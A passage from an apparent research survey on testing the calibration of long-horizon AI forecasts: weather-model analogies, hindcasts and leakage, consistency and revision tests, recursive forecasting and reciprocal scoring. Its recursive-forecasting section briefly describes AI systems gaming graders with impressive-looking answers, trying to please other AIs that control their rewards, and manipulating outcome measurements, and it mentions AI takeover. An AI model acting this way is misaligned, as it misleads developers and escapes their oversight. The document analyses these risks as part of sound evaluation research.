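Singh and colleagues also trained a version of ArchesWeatherGen without the ocean inputs, so it had to predict the sea temperature itself. After a long period of adjustment, it settled into a stable climate with the wrong average temperature. It showed no warming trend and didn't reproduce the two-to-seven-year cycle of El Niño, although its monsoon winds were still realistic after 36 years. Singh and colleagues suggest that one-day steps make slow changes in the sea hard to learn.

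These runs test stability and realistic averages, but they provide little evidence about forecasting skill or calibration. The observed sea temperatures given to the model already contain the timing of each El Niño and much of the warming, so a model can reproduce both without having predicted them.

### A warmer world than the training data

Singh and colleagues then raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2°C or 4°C. The AI models' runs stayed stable and the air warmed, but by less than the sea. In physics-based models given the extra 4°C, the air warms by about 4.5°C on average. The AI models probably responded too weakly, although the physics-based models have errors too and nobody knows the true response to such an artificial change.

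One possible reason is that a model given unfamiliar inputs tends to predict something close to the average of its training data. Singh and colleagues suggest that predicting the change at each step, instead of the next state, might reduce this. But long runs became unstable when they tried it in earlier experiments, so a design that keeps a run stable may also keep it too close to the past climate.

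Beucler and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to learn from observations alone how the climate responds to conditions that have never occurred. They want greenhouse gases and other influences to be separate inputs, so that researchers can change one while holding the others fixed. ArchesWeather receives no greenhouse gas levels, so it can't distinguish sea warming caused by El Niño from sea warming caused by carbon dioxide.

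Beucler and colleagues note that AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes even a few days ahead, so horizon isn't the only problem. Longer horizons make unfamiliar conditions more likely, so a model's average score on ordinary short forecasts may not show how well it handles them.

### Training directly at the long lead time

Instead of repeating short steps, a model can learn to predict the distant outcome in a single step. This avoids the build-up of errors but leaves far fewer separate examples to train on. Forty years of weather records contain about 58,000 six-hour steps but only about 520 separate four-week periods.

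Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, addressed the shortage of historical weather data by simulating more. They ran DLESyM, an AI model that simulates the atmosphere and sea surface, from 200 starting dates for 90 years each. They discarded the 14% of runs that became unstable and kept about 11,000 simulated years for training. They then trained a second model to predict average conditions 4 or 12 weeks ahead in one step, where DLESyM would need 126 or 392 steps.

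In tests on other DLESyM runs, training on all 11,000 simulated years improved four-week temperature scores by 14% compared with training on 40 years. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 40 years drawn at random from the whole simulation were more useful, by the measure used in training, than 100 consecutive years.

Direct training also improved calibration. In the simulated world, the new model's spread at seven days roughly matched its error without any adjustment. An ensemble of DLESyM runs was overconfident at every setting Martin and colleagues tried. They don't report the same check for real forecasts four weeks ahead.

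To forecast real weather, Martin and colleagues trained the new model further on observations from 1980 to 2016. They also tried a linear model, which predicts future temperature patterns as weighted sums of present ones. The table shows how much each method improved on the base-rate forecast of temperature four weeks ahead in 2018 to 2022.

| Method | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | −0.7% | 10.9% |
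| Neural network, observations only | −6.8% | 2.8% |
| Neural network, simulation then observations | −2.9% | 6.1% |
| Linear model, observations only | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Linear model, simulation and observations | 2.5% | 7.4% |

Training on simulated history helped both the neural network and the linear model, most clearly over the ocean. But no method significantly beat the base rate over land as a whole, and the linear model did better than the neural network. The neural network still needed correction even though it made each forecast in a single long step. Its scores in the table were calculated after subtracting its average error in past forecasts at the same lead time. Without this correction, the version trained on simulated history would have been 1% worse than the base rate over the ocean instead of 6.1% better.

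The new model can learn only what DLESyM simulates, and DLESyM's El Niño is too weak. But the fact that DLESyM produces an El Niño at all is encouraging, since its developers trained it on horizons of only a few days. Unlike the version of ArchesWeatherGen without ocean inputs, DLESyM has a separate ocean model, which takes longer time steps than its atmosphere model. That may be why it does better, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

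### How far the parallel reaches

Repeating a short forecast step can work for weather because the same physical laws apply at every step. A model that learns how air moves from the winds of 1985 can use that knowledge in 2035 if conditions are similar enough. Social forecasting may have no equally stable rules to learn, because people change their institutions and respond to what others predict. Language models also usually estimate the probability of an outcome by the deadline directly, without simulating the weeks in between, so the success of repeated steps in weather models is weak evidence about how well language models forecast at long horizons.

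Direct training on simulated history is closer to what developers of language-model forecasters might try. But the forecaster would learn the simulator's rules, which would be much harder to check for politics or technology than for the atmosphere.

The weather models' failures are more likely to carry over to language models than their successes. Although the laws of physics don't change, GenCast's seasonal probabilities were overconfident when it had to assume that the sea would stay unusually warm or cold. A language model could make the same mistake by estimating five-year bankruptcy risks as if interest rates were certain to stay at today's level. Even if it had accurate failure rates for each interest rate, its estimates could be overconfident because they left out uncertainty about interest rates.

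## How can long-horizon forecasts be tested against the past?

A five-year forecast made today can't be scored for five years, but a hindcast avoids the wait. The researcher picks a past date, gives the forecaster only the information available then, and asks about later events whose outcomes are now known. Weather services do this routinely, but a language model may have read about the outcome in training or find it through search.

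### Why recent models allow only short hindcasts

As with training questions, the forecast date can't be earlier than the model's knowledge cutoff, and the outcome can't be later than today. Any search also has to stop at the forecast date. The cutoff therefore limits the horizon:

$$\text{longest possible horizon} = \text{today} - \text{knowledge cutoff}$$

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists stated cutoffs for five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all about 20 to 26 months before the paper's first questions closed in September 2026. The actual gaps may be shorter. The paper gives early 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, but *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) gives January 2026, which would shrink that model's gap from 20 months to about eight.

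A five-year hindcast run in December 2026 needs a model whose knowledge ends by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using older models for training, because an earlier cutoff leaves more usable questions. Researchers could also use an old model for the hindcast, but they would then be testing a much weaker forecaster than the one people want to ask about 2031.

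An easier method is to tell a current model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on nine models and 470 Metaculus questions. If the instruction worked, a model would do equally well on questions that resolved before and after its real cutoff, but a 52% gap in Brier score remained between simulated and real ignorance.

### Frozen archives

The search problem is easier to solve, because forecasting agents can search saved web pages instead of the live web. Liptay and colleagues built Bench to the Future 2 from 1,417 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues' agents had written in October 2025. They saved about 10,000 pages for each question, more than 15 million documents in total, so anyone can rerun the test with the same evidence.

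The benchmark can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. Its results also show that a forecaster can be well calibrated without much skill. Among agents built on four leading models, the one using Grok 4.20 had the lowest miscalibration, at 0.003, but the worst Brier score, at 0.165. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less well calibrated, at 0.005, but had a better Brier score, 0.131, because its discrimination was almost twice as high.

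All the questions resolved by the end of December 2025, so no horizon exceeds about two and a half months. The same archive could support longer horizons later. In October 2030, researchers could give the saved pages to a model from before October 2025 and ask it about the five years in between. But the pages would have to be relevant to the new questions, and the model would be more than five years old.

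A frozen archive also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. When Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the benchmark, its forecasts appeared to reflect knowledge from after October 2025.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2026) replays Polymarket markets against a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026. The search tool returns only material written before the forecast date. The researchers can then compare each forecast with the outcome and with the market's price at the time of the forecast. Most of the forecast dates fell on the archive's last day, and the median horizon was 23 days. The researchers acknowledge that this limits what they can say about long horizons.

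They also tried forecasting from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each market's life. The timing hardly changed the scores of the two small models they tested. But Qwen3-8B scored about 0.21 throughout, only a little better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%, so it had little skill to lose by forecasting earlier.

HINDCAST is unsuitable for checking calibration because of how it selected its questions. In the original pool, 83% of markets resolved no. HINDCAST kept only markets with strong evidence on Reddit beforehand, using a check that took the outcome into account, and then balanced the set to 106 yes and 110 no. If balancing were the only change, events given a 50% chance by a forecaster who was perfectly calibrated on the original pool would happen about 83% of the time in the new set, making the forecaster look badly underconfident about yes outcomes.

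### Disguising the event

Another approach hides which event the question is about, without altering the model's memory. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) does this with five news stories, including the fight over a US ban on TikTok and an escalation of US tariffs. A program replaces every name and shifts all of a story's dates by the same random amount, up to 180 days in either direction. Three language models then try to identify the story, and the program changes more details or rejects the story if their guesses are too close. The forecaster reads the disguised story up to some date and predicts what happens next.

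Restoring the real names and dates raised the models' average calibration score by only one point out of 100. This suggests memory helped little on the yes/no questions, unless the models also recognized the disguised versions.

SocietyBench uses the word "calibration" for the average absolute distance between forecast and outcome. This is not a proper score, although Wang and colleagues found the same ranking of models with the Brier score. The score also gives less weight to distant questions: one that resolves 90 days ahead counts about a fifth as much as one that resolves on the forecast date, and a five-year question would count about 1% as much. A second set of questions, about when an event will happen, covers only events within 90 days.

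A good disguise would in principle allow a five-year hindcast with a current model, but new names wouldn't hide the pandemic in a story running from 2019 to 2024. The disguise also removes knowledge a real forecaster could properly use, such as how often a particular government carries out its threats.

### Models trained only on old text

The most direct solution is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes such a model for Polish and surveys several others.

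| Model family | Training text ends | Longest hindcast possible in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | About 114 years |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | About 113 years |
| ChronoGPT | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | About 27 years |
| TiMaGPT | Every year from 2011 to 2022 | About 15 years |

Forecasting tests of models trained only on text from before a cutoff date have so far been limited. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model classified news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, and the researchers compared these classifications with the next day's returns. They could have tested the 2013 model on events up to 13 years ahead, but they tested a horizon of only one day.

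The study measures how much training on data from after the events improves a model's predictions. When the training data ended before the year of the headline, a judgement one standard deviation more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model judged headlines from every year, the difference was 0.330 points, or 17% larger. Such leakage could matter more for well-known events such as elections, which a model is probably more likely to have memorised than one day's share prices.

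Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, come closer to a long-horizon test. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising it found each one:

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Weather forecast errors grow in a similar way, levelling off once a forecast has no skill left. But new vocabulary can also raise surprise, because a 1930 model would give the word "astronaut" a low probability even if it gave space travel a high one. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model, notes that researchers should compare such a rise with results from a control model. *A Language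 Model from 1913* (2026) scores several models with different training cutoffs on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Each model's surprise starts to rise around its own cutoff, which changes in vocabulary alone would not explain.

Testing calibration, unlike measuring surprise, requires probabilities for defined events, such as whether Britain and Germany would be at war by 1940. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the language model talkie ruled out a second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." One wrong forecast can't establish that a model is miscalibrated, but its probabilities on hundreds of such questions could.

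Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting gets worse at longer horizons and better with larger models. They estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far weaker than current systems, so researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones.

### How the answer leaks

Even talkie was trained on some text from after its cutoff date. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt's legislation, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Such leaks can happen when old books are misdated or include a modern editor's introduction. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to help turn talkie into a chatbot, which introduced some modern behavior.

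With ordinary models, a question can reveal its own answer, as the one about a civil war in Sudan before 2036 did. The revealed answer can also be no. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, and a yes could not be known before then, so a model that knows it is being graded in 2025 can work out that the answer is no.

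Questions written afterwards from news articles, like the one about Harvard's records, can also be oddly specific. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Writing questions afterwards also leaves some out. If a company closes in early 2025, few people will later write a question about its revenue that autumn, although forecasters in 2024 could reasonably have asked one.

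Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Nobel Peace Prize winner Nihon Hidankyo and got a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize, which the committee didn't announce until October 2024. Karkar and Chopra also found articles from after their date limit, some of which effectively gave the answer.

Even when search results are correctly dated, their ranking reflects what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Official figures can also change. Enron restated several years of earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers a forecaster would have seen.

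Stated knowledge cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. Starting forecasts from a model's release date is safer, but it shortens the possible horizon further.

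Leakage can also hide a loss of skill at longer horizons. Suppose a forecaster's true Brier score is 0.10 at one month and 0.20 at five years. If a fifth of the answers at each horizon leak and the forecaster gets those exactly right, the scores become 0.08 and 0.16. The five-year score improves more, so the forecaster's skill seems to decline less with the horizon than it really does.

### When 100 questions are worth five

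A hindcast with no leakage can still contain very little information. A recession between 2027 and 2031 would affect five-year questions about unemployment, bankruptcies, elections and government debt, so their outcomes would tend to go the same way. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions tell us as much about the average outcome as this number of independent ones:

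$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 100 questions and a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, the effective number of questions is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is five.

| Questions | Effective number, correlation 0.02 | Effective number, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
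| 100 | 34 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 5.0 |

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 40% chance. If the outcomes were independent, the share that happened would usually be within five percentage points of 40%. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the typical deviation would be 22 points, so a share of 18% or 62% would not be good evidence of miscalibration.

The forecaster in the earlier example said 63% when the true chance was 39%, an error that about 32 independent questions would expose. If outcomes within a five-year period had a correlation of 0.2, no number of questions from a single period would be enough. Exposing the error would take 100 questions in each of seven separate periods, or 35 years. Choosing questions on unrelated subjects lowers the correlation and helps far more than adding similar ones.

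Overlapping periods reduce the information further. Someone who made five-year forecasts every January from 2010 to 2020 would have eleven sets of forecasts but only three five-year periods that don't overlap. The periods covered by the last five sets would all include the arrival of Covid-19.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is easier, because a shock that hurts both of them partly cancels out. But Paleka and colleagues warn that when a shock affects many questions at once, a forecaster can come out ahead by gambling. Suppose a 50/50 election decides every question in a test. An honest forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25. One who bets everything on one candidate scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1. If ten forecasters gamble this way and pick sides at random, the leader will almost certainly be one of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the hindcast from several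 separate dates, so that the election result is already known at some of them.

### A test over 150 years

Economists have records long enough to do this. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, collected 136 annual series, each about 150 years long, on ten subjects such as growth, inflation and interest rates. The data cover up to 18 countries for each subject. They tested six simple statistical models as follows:

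1. Fit the model to the first 48 years of a series, such as 1871 to 1918.
2. Forecast a range that should contain the average of the next 10 years with 68% probability. Do the same for 25 and 50 years.
3. Check whether the actual average fell inside each range.
4. Move forward one year, refit the model and repeat until the data run out.

A calibrated model's ranges should contain the outcome 68% of the time. The table gives the median result across series, with the middle half of the results in brackets where the spread matters. A series tends to drift back toward its long-run average in the autoregressive model but not in a random walk.

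| Series and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, inflation and similar, autoregressive | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Growth, inflation and similar, random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Interest rates and similar, random walk | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |
| Interest rates and similar, each year independent | 13% | 9% | 4% |

Lunsford and West found that, with a suitable model, calibration was reasonably good at 10 years and tolerable at 25. They found no well-calibrated model at 50 years. An unsuitable model was poorly calibrated even at 10 years, so knowing whether a series tends to return to its average mattered more than whether the horizon was 10 or 25 years.

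A forecaster could reach the right coverage with some ranges that are far too wide and others that are too narrow. Lunsford and West therefore also used a score that starts with the range's width and, if the outcome fell outside the range, adds 6.25 times the distance by which it did. On growth and similar series, the random walk's ten-year score was typically about three times as bad as that of the model that treats each year as independent.

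The growth data provide little independent evidence about long-horizon forecasts. Each country has 93 ten-year forecasts, but at most ten that don't overlap, and only two non-overlapping 50-year forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated model would miss two independent outcomes about 10% of the time, so some of the wide spread at 50 years is chance. Wars and financial crises also hit many countries at once, so adding countries adds less evidence than it seems to.

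The test involves some hindsight. It uses the latest revised figures, and it uses data from the whole period to separate subjects that return to an average from those that may not. A forecaster in 1918 would have had to choose a model without that data.

Researchers could copy the design with ChronoGPT's yearly models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes instruction-following versions that could answer forecasting questions, though less capably than current models. Five separate five-year periods fit between 1999 and 2024. With 100 questions in each period and a correlation of 0.2 between questions in the same period, the whole test would provide as much information as about 24 independent questions, which is too few to detect the 63% forecaster. If covering more subjects halved the correlation, the equivalent would be about 46 independent questions,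 which is enough.

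## Can a forecast be scored before its outcome is known?

A hindcast needs a model whose training data doesn't include the outcome, which rules out today's best models at horizons of several years. Researchers can instead look for errors in a forecast while its question is still open. A small panel of experts surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) ranked checking forecasts that have only partly resolved among the highest priorities for research on AI forecasting. Some methods use only the forecasts themselves, while others replace the missing outcome with a later forecast, other people's forecasts or an early indicator.

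### Consistency checks

A forecaster's probabilities for related questions must be consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic test of this. A program starts with ordinary questions and writes related ones, such as the opposite of a question or whether two events will both happen. The forecaster answers each question separately, and the program checks the answers against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, must equal the probability that both happen.

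Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a treaty will be in force at the end of 2030 and a 60% chance that it won't. A trader could sell the model a $1 contract on each for a total of $1.10, and would pay out only $1 whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by this guaranteed profit, but they assume a market whose prices move as the trader trades, so the profit can't grow without limit. For the two rules above, the answers give two estimates, $p$ and $q$, of the same probability, and the profit is

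$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right)$$

In the treaty example, $p$ is 0.5, and the 60% for the opposite implies that $q$ is 0.4. The profit is about 0.01, the level at which a forecaster fails the check. The profit is zero if the two estimates agree. The same ten-point gap gives a larger profit near certainty, so estimates of 89% and 99% give 0.057.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate by comparing this measure with Brier scores across forecasters built on eight language models. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 written from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

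| Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|
| A, B if A happens, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined correlations are only slightly higher than those for the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Consistency is therefore partly a measure of how capable a model is. The conditional rules had much higher correlations, but with so few models and so many correlations, some of the highest values may be partly due to chance.

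All of these questions resolved between May and August 2024, less than a year after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the correlations are evidence about horizons of months. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. OpenForecaster-8B became more consistent on questions like these. Once the questions resolve, researchers could test whether the models that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate over four years.

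Some of the rules are easy to satisfy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten, including the rule about opposites, but fails the two conditional rules in the table and one about whether either of two events will happen. On the news questions, these three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy.

A more sophisticated forecaster can pass all ten checks with a wrong yearly rate, such as the 20% in the earlier example. Forcing a model to be consistent doesn't solve this. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy a rule, the forecasts broke that rule less often but did not reliably become more accurate.

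### Revision tests

A forecaster who expects to say 50% next month should already say 50% today. More generally, today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might give tomorrow, so the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. A five-year forecast updated monthly produces many revisions that can be checked for predictability long before the outcome is known.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a statistical test on this principle. For a forecast that goes from $p_0$ to $p_n$ in $n$ revisions, they compare

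$$\text{movement} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 \qquad \text{uncertainty reduction} = p_0(1-p_0) - p_n(1-p_n)$$

If the forecaster updates correctly, the total movement by the time the question resolves equals the starting uncertainty on average. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is tails, her forecast falls to 0% and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the total movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

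The test also works on open questions. If a forecast for 2031 goes from 50% to 70% and back twice in four months, the movement is 0.16 and the uncertainty reduction is zero. One such record could be chance, but hundreds like it would show that the forecaster overreacts to news.

| Forecasts | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|
| 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events, 2011–14 | 1.20 |
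| Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange | 1.05 |
| A baseball website's chances of winning, updated during games | 0.93 |

The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% too much. The ratio was 1.32 without the final outcomes, so the test would have detected the excess while the questions were still open. The excess also tended to persist, since among people who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

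The evidence linking predictable revisions to inaccurate forecasts comes from a different version of the test. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a language model's starting probability predicts its next revision, using a slope that should be zero. With a slope of 0.04, a forecast that starts at 80% tends to gain about 2.4 points relative to one that starts at 20%, so the model becomes more convinced of what it already thought.

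When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. On forecasting questions, combinations with slopes near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, while those with slopes near 0.04 did worse than 0.25. These revisions happened while a model reasoned about a single answer, so they don't show how a model would revise its forecasts over months as news arrives.

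Revisions can also improve a forecast's accuracy, but the improvement can't be measured until the outcome is known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks an AI agent's probabilities as it researches 229 ForecastBench questions. The agent's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded probabilities.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compare a model's revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd, so they don't have to wait for outcomes. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, small open models revised their forecasts far too little by this standard. But the comparison is reliable only if the crowd revises its own forecasts well. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*,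 found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most news about an event five years away is weak evidence, so people may be especially likely to overreact when making long-horizon forecasts.

Random variation in a language model's answers can look like overreaction. If its monthly forecasts vary randomly by 5 percentage points, that adds 0.005 to the movement at each revision, or 0.06 over a year. A five-year forecast that starts at 50% has only 0.25 of uncertainty to resolve, or about 0.05 a year, so the forecasts would seem to move more than twice as much as they should. Averaging ten answers each month would cut the added movement to 0.006 a year. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to AI agents and uses a statistical correction for this noise.

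A forecaster who says 30% every month passes Augenblick and Rabin's test until the question resolves, because the forecasts show no movement and no uncertainty reduction. The test can also hardly detect a wrong starting point. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who began at 60% when they should have said 50%, but then updated correctly. With 100 records, the test flagged them 6% of the time, just above its false-alarm rate of 5%. They point out that this may be an advantage for studying how people reason, but it is a serious weakness for checking long-horizon calibration.

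Checking whether forecasts drift in one direction works better, and it caught the same mistake 52% of the time. In the yearly-rate example, the forecaster gives each event a 63% chance of happening within five years. If 18% of the events happened in the first year, as she expects, her average forecast would stay at 63%. Only 9.5% happen, and she lowers her forecast for the rest to 55%, so the average falls to 59%. By the earlier formula, detecting this error would take about 135 independent questions after one year, compared with 32 after five years. But the drift appears only because her rate is already wrong in the first year. If she were right about 2027 and wrong about 2031, her average forecast would not have drifted yet.

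### Recursive forecasting

The next method makes the later forecasts part of the reward. In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal published by Redwood Research, Arun imagines an AI model that developers have always rewarded soon after it answered. Its one-month forecasts are excellent because outcomes determined the reward for them. On longer questions, a grader judged the answer immediately, so the model learned to write forecasts that look impressive. It may be able to make good three-month forecasts but have no incentive to try.

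Arun suggests replacing the long forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, the chain works like this:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts the forecast it will give on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts the forecast it will give on 7 October, and the developers use this answer to score the August one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, and the developers use this answer to score the September one.
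4. After the election, the result determines the score for October.

Each forecast receives its reward within about a month. If the October model gives its best estimate of the result, the September model scores highest by doing the same, and so does the August model. Temporal difference learning, a standard training method, uses the same idea, moving each estimate toward the next one.

The chain also carries mistakes backwards. Suppose the candidate's true chance is 60%, and no relevant news arrives before the election.

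| | No errors | October is 10 points too high | Every step adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October forecast | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| September forecast | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| August forecast | 60% | 70% | 90% |

In the middle column, the August and September models predict the next forecast perfectly, so they earn full marks for an answer that is 10 points too high. In the last column, the model favours the candidate at every step, and the bias builds up. Arun expects training to correct this, because each added bias produces an error that the developers can penalize a month later. But the October error shows up only in election results, and it takes many elections to tell a 70% chance from a 60% one.

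Over five years, a chain with monthly steps has 60 scores, and 59 of them compare one forecast with another. A model that gave the same wrong forecast every month would get 59 perfect scores. Arun therefore considers the final outcome essential, since without it any forecast would score well as long as later forecasts agreed with it.

Developers could test all the links within a year instead of one after another. In 2027 they could compare the five-year forecasts made in 2026 with new four-year forecasts on the same questions, the old four-year forecasts with new three-year ones, and so on down to the old one-year forecasts, which they could compare with outcomes. Every link would pass if, at each probability, the old forecasts matched the new ones or the outcomes on average. Trusting a forecast for 2031 on this basis assumes that the links will still hold in later years, and all the evidence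 would come from a single year's news.

Arun lists other conditions:

- The developers must control the rewards until the last step, so the method suits events that resolve well before any AI takeover. A model that expected other AIs to control its rewards would try to please them instead.
- Nobody should be able to tamper with the measurement of the outcome.
- The forecast shouldn't influence the event. If AI companies read a forecast that their rivals will speed up, they may speed up too and make it come true.
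- Developers shouldn't train another model to achieve a good forecast, because that model could learn to manipulate the measurements.
- The forecasting model has to believe that the developers will really score it this way.

The case for the method rests on this reasoning about incentives, and no experiment has yet shown that the method makes distant forecasts more accurate.

### Scoring against other people's forecasts

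Reciprocal scoring does not require a known outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, each forecaster's best strategy is to try to find the true answer.

A randomized experiment tested a version of reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching other people's forecasts. On 4 and 5 June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. The accuracy group could win prizes for accurate forecasts, the reciprocal group could win them for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the control group could win only by lottery. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group,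 −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group.

Karger and colleagues also scored the full range of values that people considered possible, which is closer to a test of calibration. On this measure, the accuracy group did significantly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51). So reciprocal scoring is a good way to make people try, at least over a horizon of less than four weeks and when the panel they are trying to match is accurate. The superforecasters scored −0.87 on the first measure.

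Forecasters can also agree without putting in any effort. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, they earn the same whichever answer they all give. Including one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent rules out the two lazy answers. Friends in opposite groups could also coordinate their answers, so the organisers need to keep the groups anonymous.

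An error that diligent forecasters share is harder to remove. A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who perfectly predicted the superforecasters' median forecast would have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) combines reciprocal scoring with the use of a later, better-informed forecast. People report probabilities one after another and can see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with some fixed probability, and nearly everyone's payment then depends on how close they were to the final report. The last forecaster has seen the most information, so their report is a reasonable stand-in for the outcome. However, it can include only what participants know when the market closes, so if the market closes in 2026, the final report can't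 reflect anything learned between 2027 and 2031.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is a fact related to the outcome that becomes known before it. If the question is whether a technology will reach the mass market by 2031, an indicator might be whether a pilot plant opens by 2027. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive".

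Holzmann and Klar (2022), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, give a condition under which a substitute preserves the ranking of forecasts. Given everything known when the forecasters answered, the substitute must have the same expected value as the true outcome. With the Brier score, the reason is simple. For two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$, the difference between their scores is

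$$(x_1-y)^2 - (x_2-y)^2 = (x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2-2y)$$

The right-hand side contains $y$ but not $y^2$, so replacing $y$ with anything with the same average leaves the expected difference unchanged. Suppose 60% of technologies with a pilot plant reach the mass market in time and 10% of the others do. The scorer can then use 0.6 or 0.1 in place of the unknown outcome, provided the forecasters knew nothing else that would change those chances.

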